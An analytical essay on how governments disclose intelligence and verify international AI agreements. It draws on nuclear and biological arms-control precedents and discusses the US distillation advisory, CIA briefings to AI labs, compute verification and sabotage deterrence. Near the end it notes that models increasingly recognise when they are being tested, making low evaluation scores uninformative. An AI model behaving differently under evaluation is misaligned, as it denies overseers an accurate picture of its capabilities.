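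Carnegie and Carson gathered new data on intelligence disclosures and studied every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their argument predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in facilities is harder to interpret, because researchers can count only the facilities that somebody eventually discovered, and several countries gave up nuclear programmes around the end of the Cold War for unrelated reasons.

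Secrecy also has drawbacks for the body. Governments that supply intelligence gain quiet influence over it because they choose which suspicions to pass on, and an organisation that is supposed to be open acts on evidence that not all its members can see. The accused state may not see it either. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that it could not hand over, and Iran called them forgeries. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to arms control.

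No international body does this job for AI, so a government with secret evidence about a rival's AI programme has to choose whether to tell the public, its allies, its own companies or the rival.

### Naming the 9M729

The United States spent more than four years deciding how much to say about a Russian cruise missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that American officials had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They began raising it with Moscow in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but did not identify the missile or give any evidence.

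The United States told Russia more than it told the public. By April 2018, according to the State Department, American officials had given Russia the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia continued to deny any violation and to ask for more information. American officials took these requests as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the missile. But an innocent government would also have asked questions, so the requests alone were weak evidence of guilt.

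According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the State Department publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in December 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said that its range was legal and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test that September. Publishing the name probably revealed little to Russia, since the United States had already shared details with it in private. But it led Russia to change its story, and other countries could see the change without access to American secrets.

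The fullest public explanation is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters from November 2018. Coats said that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles that would later go on ships or aircraft, and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could look legal on its own. Together they showed a violation only if both involved the same missile, and Coats did not explain how American intelligence knew that they did, which was presumably the detail most likely to expose a source.

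On 11 July 2018, the allies declared that Russia appeared to be violating the treaty, but they called a violation only "the most plausible assessment" in the absence of a credible Russian answer (NATO, 2019). In December, their foreign ministers fully backed the American finding. Public agreement had taken four years, though secrecy can't explain all of the delay. Allies could have received private briefings, and some European governments worried that endorsing the charge would hasten the end of the treaty. President Trump removed much of that worry in October 2018 by announcing that the United States would withdraw anyway. The December endorsement is therefore poor evidence that Coats's details changed anyone's mind.

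The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations often weakens the rules it is supposed to protect, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the cheats. They say governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. The INF case fits the second mechanism, the added sense of threat, fairly well, since Washington began to consider new intermediate-range missiles of its own. But if Washington had stayed silent, the United States would still have been bound by the treaty while Russia kept its missiles.

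### What a public model gives away

An analyst who works only from public data can show every source without endangering anyone. The risk comes from publishing the indicators, because a rival that knows what the analyst is looking for can hide or fake it.

Publishing each signal's weight is even riskier than publishing the list of signals. Suppose a simple model gives 3 points for unexplained chip purchases, 2 for a halt in researchers' publications and 1 for a burst of hiring, and it flags a hidden project at 5 points or more. A rival that does all three scores 6. If the rival knows only the list, it might cancel the hiring, score 5 and still be flagged. If it also knows the weights and the threshold, it can hire as planned, let its researchers publish some harmless papers and avoid the flag with a score of 4.

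Analysts don't have to publish everything or nothing, since they can release each part of a model separately.

| What to release | Who gains | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Allies, legislators and the public | Knowledge of what others suspect |
| Probability | Officials weighing a decision, and anyone who later scores the forecast | A hint of how close the accuser is to acting |
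| Data | Other analysts, who can find mistakes | A list of sources to close |
| Indicators | Companies and allies watching for the same behaviour | A list of things to hide or stage |
| Weights | Critics checking whether one judgement drives the result | The cheapest way to lower its score |
| Code | Researchers who want to rerun or repair the model | A way to test a disguise in advance |
| Track record | Anyone deciding how far to trust the analyst | Little, unless the record reveals how the analyst caught earlier projects |

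The track record is usually the best thing to publish first, since it helps outsiders a lot and the rival very little. Analysts should decide case by case which indicators to disclose. Revealing that they look for cooling equipment in satellite images is fairly safe, because a big data centre can't run without it. It is riskier to reveal that they count research papers, because a government can easily arrange for more to be published.

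Openness also benefits an innocent rival. If the rival learns that its chip purchases look suspicious, it can explain them, and the analyst may discover an error that would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

Outsiders have less reason to trust a model with hidden indicators, because its owner could rewrite them after the event. The owner can guard against this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the indicators before the event. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and anyone who later receives the document can recalculate it to check that the text hasn't changed. Nobody can realistically work out the text from the hash, provided the owner added enough random characters to make the text impossible to guess. But an analyst could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so outsiders also need to know how many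 forecasts the analyst hashed.

Another option is to let a trusted outsider read the secret material, as Anthropic did with METR. This resembles the IAEA's arrangement, except that Anthropic was sharing its own secrets rather than a rival's.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale before the White House made the same accusation in April 2026. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much more detailed accusation in their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

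The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they allege that these companies breached American developers' terms of use by taking billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from their models. They also allege that the companies used resellers and proxy services to hide this, and that distillation is central to how they build models. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

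The agencies were far less specific about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that the agencies alleged the government knew of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it directed them. If the agencies used "likely" in its usual official sense, they saw roughly a two in three chance that the government knew.

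The disclosure dilemma could explain the difference. American developers' records could show what the companies did, and publishing that evidence would put no spy at risk. Evidence of what officials in Beijing knew would probably have to come from an informant or an intercepted message. But the agencies may have had little evidence about Beijing, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. The advisory and the developers' earlier complaints may also rest on the same records, so analysts shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

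The advisory is detailed enough for outsiders to check some of it. The agencies list American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong, so the error doesn't refute the accusation. It is still a reason to want the underlying records.

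Beijing could have used that slip in its replies but apparently didn't. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the claims unfounded and credited China's AI to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the allegations against any particular company. The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and protecting a monopoly. It offered "constructive and professional discussions" but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

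These replies are weak evidence either way, because a government could have issued them whether it knew about the distillation or had never asked the companies what they were doing. The commerce ministry's defence also illustrates Carnegie and Carson's warning about publicity, because accusing six leading companies of the same practice makes it easier to argue that the practice is normal.

Besides naming companies, the agencies publicly advised American developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, heavy use relative to the number of subscriptions, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A distiller who reads this can raise usage on new accounts gradually. The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, even though they believe Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures. Publishing still made some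 sense, since many cloud providers and resellers need the advice and secret briefings would not easily reach them all. But the agencies could have published the accusation and sent the most easily evaded indicators only to the companies that needed them.

### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

Three months later, a leak revealed that another US agency was sharing its findings only with a small group. On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis to help them keep their lead over China. According to the summary in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), a new CIA unit briefs the companies on where China's AI work is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and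 Elon Musk's AI company as recipients. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is.

The US government has not publicly defended the programme or confirmed that it exists. The Post's account rests on one current and two former officials, and the current official said Congress had been told. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) adds that the CIA declined to comment or to explain how the briefings fit with a 2022 presidential order, which rules out collecting foreign trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies". A lawyer for the agency might argue that the rule concerns the purpose of collection and that the CIA collected this material for national security, but the officials' description of the aim makes that argument harder.

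The Chinese government replied the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), Mao said that Beijing was "gravely concerned". She accused US intelligence agencies of having "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and of stealing other countries' trade secrets, and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. The Post described briefings on China's strategy and progress. Such briefings need not contain trade secrets, but nobody outside the programme can check whether these do.

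Briefing a few companies protects sources better than publishing, but those companies compete with the Chinese laboratories that the CIA describes, and could gain money or lighter regulation from a frightening briefing. They also can't easily check it. If their executives repeat its conclusions in public without naming the source, analysts may mistake a single CIA judgement for the independent views of five companies. Beijing might also guess what the CIA had learned about Chinese research if several American laboratories suddenly took up the same obscure technique.

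For a Chinese analyst, the report is itself a public signal of an undisclosed American policy. It is decent evidence that Washington treats the companies as national assets, but much weaker evidence about whether Washington wants to direct them, because a government can help companies with intelligence and still let them decide what to train.

### What the observed state can show

A state under observation can also release information to keep a rival from mistaking its plans for something worse. Some clarifications carry little risk. Washington could tell Chinese readers that "Super Intelligence" is now its official name for all AI. Beijing could say whether the warning in Qiushi about human survival reflects a decision by the leadership. Neither statement would reveal a military secret, though a government that benefits from ambiguity may prefer to stay silent.

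A disclosure has to address the fact in dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was slightly longer than a legal one only because it held a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away, calling the display a public relations event. Their criticism was reasonable, because the dispute was about the missile's range, which can't be determined by looking at a canister, and Russia could have put on the same display whether or not the missile was legal.

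Patell and Guest consider the much harder case of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. They call this a strategy of restraint. It is meant to make a rival less likely to start a war before the United States could gain that advantage.

The rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, it thinks there is an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that Washington would then use it to crush the rival. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance of being crushed. If being crushed would be a loss of 10 and an early war a loss of 3, war looks worthwhile when that chance is above 30%. Persuading the rival to lower the last figure from 60% to 50% brings the total down to 28%, just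 below the threshold. The example illustrates why Patell and Guest think modest measures could help a rival that is unsure, while one that is certain of both the American advantage and hostile intentions would be very hard to reassure.

Their main proposals range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Repeat assurances through regular diplomacy | Talk is cheap |
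| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how AI models should behave | Models don't follow such rules reliably |
| Give Congress fuller reports on secret AI weapons | Rivals may conclude that new weapons are coming |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | A short attack by machines might fall outside the law's wording |
| Keep many American AI chips in another country, which could seize them after an attack | The loss may be too small, or the United States might take the chips back |
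| Build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | Either side might fool the sensors, and the United States could build other weapons |

The chips illustrate a result from the mathematical model. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by attacking its rival. If it has already spent 120 on a gesture of goodwill, that money is gone, so attacking still leaves it 100 better off. If it would lose the 120 only by attacking, attacking leaves it 20 worse off. Reassurance of this kind therefore needs a penalty that depends on later behaviour and exceeds the gain from attacking. American companies could keep using chips abroad over the internet, which would make it easier to leave them there for years.

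Patell and Guest also recognise that reassurance can backfire. New rules on AI weapons would suggest that officials expect to have such weapons, which could speed up the competition or even provoke an attack. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of an overwhelming advantage. That may be too optimistic about a rival that already expects the worst. Moscow, for example, interpreted late-night office lights as a sign of preparations for war.

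The proposals are designed for the United States and leave open how other countries could adapt them. China could also put chips abroad or publish rules for its models. It would benefit less from the measures that involve a legislature, because its legislature does not restrain its leaders the way Congress can restrain a president.

To trust the guarantees about AI systems themselves, a rival would need to believe that the systems it knows about could not or would not help to crush it, and that there are no others. The United States could provide strong evidence for the first claim by opening its known models to inspection, though this could reveal how to build them. No amount of information about those models would prove that there are no others, because a government with a secret model could publish the same information.

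## Moving from an estimate to verification

A government can't prove that it has no secret AI model, but it can agree to let others look for one. Their search may lead to a compliance finding, a formal judgement of whether a state is keeping an agreement. An estimate gives only a probability, while a finding of breach requires a rule that the state accepted and evidence that a particular act broke it. Washington could be 85% sure that Beijing has a hidden training site and still have no breach to allege, because no treaty forbids such sites.

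A finding of noncompliance can also leave the most important estimate unresolved. In June 2025 the board of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Days later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, so other governments still had to estimate what Iran intended.

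An AI agreement could borrow this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors could then report a breach without first proving what the state had refused to show them.

### From a suspicion to an inspection

The IAEA uses open sources to decide what to ask and where to look. Its *Information collection and evaluation* explains that most of the agency's information comes from states' own reports on their nuclear material and facilities. Analysts compare these reports with inspection results, government documents, scientific papers and commercial satellite images. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the state about it and may send inspectors. Other governments also volunteer information, but this is a very small part of the total.

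A tip can still matter a great deal. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister said publicly that a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Satellite images suggested that somebody was clearing the site. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared. The accusation and the images were good reasons to inspect the site, but they could not have revealed the particles.

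Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors estimate a 20% chance that a country has one hidden AI site among 1,000 industrial buildings, and they can visit ten. Ten buildings chosen at random would have a 1% chance of including the site, if it exists. Suppose that using purchase records and satellite images to choose the buildings raises that chance to 30%. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a hidden site from 20% to about 15%. The inspectors should also make some random visits, in case the rival learns how they choose.

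The IAEA paid little attention to undeclared sites until it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues explain in *IAEA Safeguards* that before 1991 inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared, although their legal mandate was wider. The agency admitted in its statement for 1991 that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared sites. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access.

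It is still hard to establish that a state has declared everything. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The IAEA's inspectors are experienced and look for substances that leave physical traces. Inspectors checking AI declarations would start without either advantage.

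### Three kinds of AI commitment

How much outsiders can check depends heavily on what a state has promised.

| Commitment | What public signals can show | What needs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on large computing sites | Buildings, cooling, power lines and some chip purchases | What the chips are doing, and whether the list of sites is complete |
| Limits on research | Papers, hiring and sudden silences | Experiments, code and unpublished results |
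| Human control of nuclear decisions | Laws, doctrine, speeches and some software purchases | How warning and launch systems work in practice |

### Checking computing sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above a limit such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above about 10²². It would also ban groups of more than about 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

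An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A single unmonitored group that size could therefore complete a modest training run but couldn't complete a banned one soon. Many groups working together could go much faster. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient today, but accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

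To enforce such limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Future chips could reveal their locations by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place.

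Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One of Scher and Thiergart's more practical ideas is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little capacity, but it could not easily join a large training run, in which groups of chips have to exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. Most of the other techniques need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology.

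Baker and colleagues offer the fullest plan for combining such methods. They consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the work the state described, and that those models, data and code meet the agreed rules. They must also rule out undeclared work in known data centres, and rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Six "layers" of methods could each, if fully developed, cover all four tasks:

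1. Security features inside the chips record what they run.
2. Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors such as power meters help inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

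A state that cheats carefully will look for the violation that is least likely to be detected. If one layer of verification would expose a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the state would build the hidden data centre, and that layer would have only a 20% chance of catching it.

Several weak layers can together be much more likely to detect a hidden site than any one alone, if they fail for different reasons. With invented numbers, three independent layers that each have a 30% chance of exposing the site would together have a 66% chance. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but the last three seem less so, because whistleblowing, interviews and much of spying all depend on an insider talking or making a mistake. A project with a small, loyal staff might defeat all three, and their combined chance would then be much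 closer to 30%.

This matters because governments could use those three layers soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

### Checking research

Limits on computing sites would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of each chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 possible methods governments could use to verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

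Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. This is especially problematic for the draft treaty because a laboratory could repeat much of that work with half the chips the treaty would allow outside monitored sites.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with the final steps of making a bomb, which can take place in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material instead. AI inspectors could likewise concentrate on the point where a secret discovery needs a lot of computing power. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually want to use a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run on the monitored clusters, they might notice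 a method that nobody had declared. These reviews would not catch a state that also had a large secret cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

The people working on a secret project could also reveal it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for governments to watch or interview. Rewards could encourage some of them to talk. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for a whistleblower's family. Another model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so.

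These methods will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because projects will involve fewer people who might defect. Scher remains unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

Published papers would help mainly with people who openly defy the ban, perhaps because they think it is wrong.

### Checking human control of nuclear weapons

Most of these methods would not help verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues include limits on military models in their framework, but note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Software that filters radar warnings might run on a few chips, far below any threshold for monitoring.

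A state could invite foreign officers to watch a launch drill or let them question the crews. It could also show them a physical switch that software can't operate. The drill would prove that a person took part that day, but not what software had done beforehand or whether another system could bypass the switch.

A full inspection of the command system would answer more of these questions, but it would also show an enemy where to attack, so no nuclear power is likely to allow it. Rival governments will probably have to rely on estimates of whether the promise is being kept.

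### When inspections reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that they help the inspecting side win a war, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

In a simplified version of their model, a state has no reason to cheat if:

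[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. R is what the cheating state would lose if the deal ended, G is the gain from arming successfully, and c is the cost of trying.

Suppose cheating has a 10% chance of success (p), success is worth 50 (G), the expense of cheating is 1 (c), and the reward for complying is 10 (R). Before counting the reward it puts at risk, cheating brings an expected gain of 4, and monitors need at least a 33% chance of catching it to deter it. But inspections that thorough may also make it easier for the inspecting side to attack. That side will then want more from the deal, which leaves less to reward the other. If R falls to 5, monitors need a 78% chance, and the inspections required may reveal even more.

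Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared revealing its military weakness, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count by spying. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Domestic politics also affected these cases, so the trade-off may not explain all the failures. But the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so they are hard to dismiss as exceptions.

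For AI data centres, the severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors want to know. Satellites can usually see a large site, so confirming that it exists reveals little. A count of its chips is more sensitive because it helps a rival judge how much computing power the state could mobilise in a crisis. Checking what the chips do is far more sensitive, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector could also steal a model's weights and so obtain the model itself, without the attack needed to exploit a missile base's weaknesses.

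*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how fear of spying can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and their demands increase the fear. Better analysis could make this worse, because a rival might use AI to work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports, or store the reports until it has a system that can. Daley therefore wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what each channel has revealed. Baker and colleagues have similar hopes for devices that both sides have examined. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government.

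In the meantime, governments may limit an agreement to what they can verify, as they did with the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A first AI agreement might similarly cover large data centres and declared training runs, and leave out research.

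### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A big programme can stay hidden if it looks like ordinary industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley draws on its comparison of missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon.

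The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and did make some. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk strengthened Western governments' suspicions, but they still badly underestimated the programme's scale. They learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

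British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian medicine, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that an offensive programme had existed. Russia agreed that year to further visits but never opened its military biological laboratories to the British and Americans.

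Many Soviet officials had assumed that the United States was hiding a programme too, although the Americans had given up biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, joined a return visit to American sites in December 1991 and later said the visit had convinced him that the American programme no longer existed.

The convention had no inspectors, so this was a failure of national intelligence, and regular inspections might have done better. For AI, the case supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows that a government may have to wait years for one. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. A secret AI project inside a commercial data centre could be even harder to recognise, because it might use the same equipment as the legal work next to it.

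### Threatening sabotage instead

If verification is so difficult, rivals might try to restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call one such arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a strike on its data centres. Neither side would bid for sole control because each would expect the other to respond this way.

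The threat works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they can't reliably tell. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if better algorithms matter as much. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, since an agent who monitors a rival's progress may also steal its methods.

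Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials. METR's study of Anthropic is stronger evidence, because counting chips would not have revealed the speed-up that METR found.

Other critics doubt the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack over it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits a rival must not cross are unclear and that nobody can monitor them.

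False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line this year. Intelligence agencies would raise an alarm 80% of the time if it had, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. When an alarm comes, the chance that it is real is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

About seven in ten alarms would be false. Yet if leaders think that ignoring a real threat would be far worse than attacking a harmless project, a 30% chance that the alarm is real may be enough for them to attack. Leaders who fear superintelligence more will act on weaker evidence.

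In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They want governments to discuss their limits in advance and begin with milder forms of sabotage, so that a mistake need not start a war. The clearest limit they propose is on AI research that runs with no human involvement. They expect moving from such research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that states would accept inspections more readily if the alternative were sabotage.

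Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would fear each other even without the doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage acceptable also makes it easier for a frightened government to act on a false alarm. It is also hard to tell whether a laboratory has crossed the proposed limit, because that depends on how much people still contribute to the work inside it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out because, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, security at most laboratories is poor. If laboratories improve their security, the arrangement becomes less stable.

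The Cold War gives some support to the hope that deterrence will lead to verification, since the superpowers signed arms agreements while threatening each other with destruction. But they could count each other's missiles, and they had much less success verifying agreements on biological weapons.

### Testing each other's models

Rivals that agreed to check each other's AI models would have to make sure that they were testing the right model, that the test leaked no secrets, and that the result was meaningful. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Comparing code and weights could then show whether the tested model was the one in use. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state.

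The two sides could write the test questions together, but each could then train its model on them. It would be safer for each side to write half the questions and keep them sealed until the day of the test. Even then, a low score would prove little. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that evaluators can't establish the upper limit of what a model can do. An unexpectedly high score would be more informative, because it might show that a state had continued research it had promised to stop.

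A neutral panel could examine material that neither government would show the other. Daley proposes a jointly trusted panel that would protect sensitive methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Both governments would have to trust the panel with their secrets, and each would probably suspect the members the other had chosen. A government would probably redact even more of the panel's report than Anthropic redacted of METR's.

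It would be easier to begin with the models that analysts use to find suspicious sites. Both countries could run their models on an agreed set of satellite images of data centres, hospitals and factories, then compare how many data centres the models missed and how many false alarms they raised. For a harder test, each country could set up ten small clusters on its own territory and challenge the other to find them. Finding all ten would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a method that detects only 74% of such sites would still find all ten about one time in twenty.

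One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Each government would have to decide how well to perform, because a good result would reassure its rival about verification but also show the rival which of its own sites it needs to hide better.
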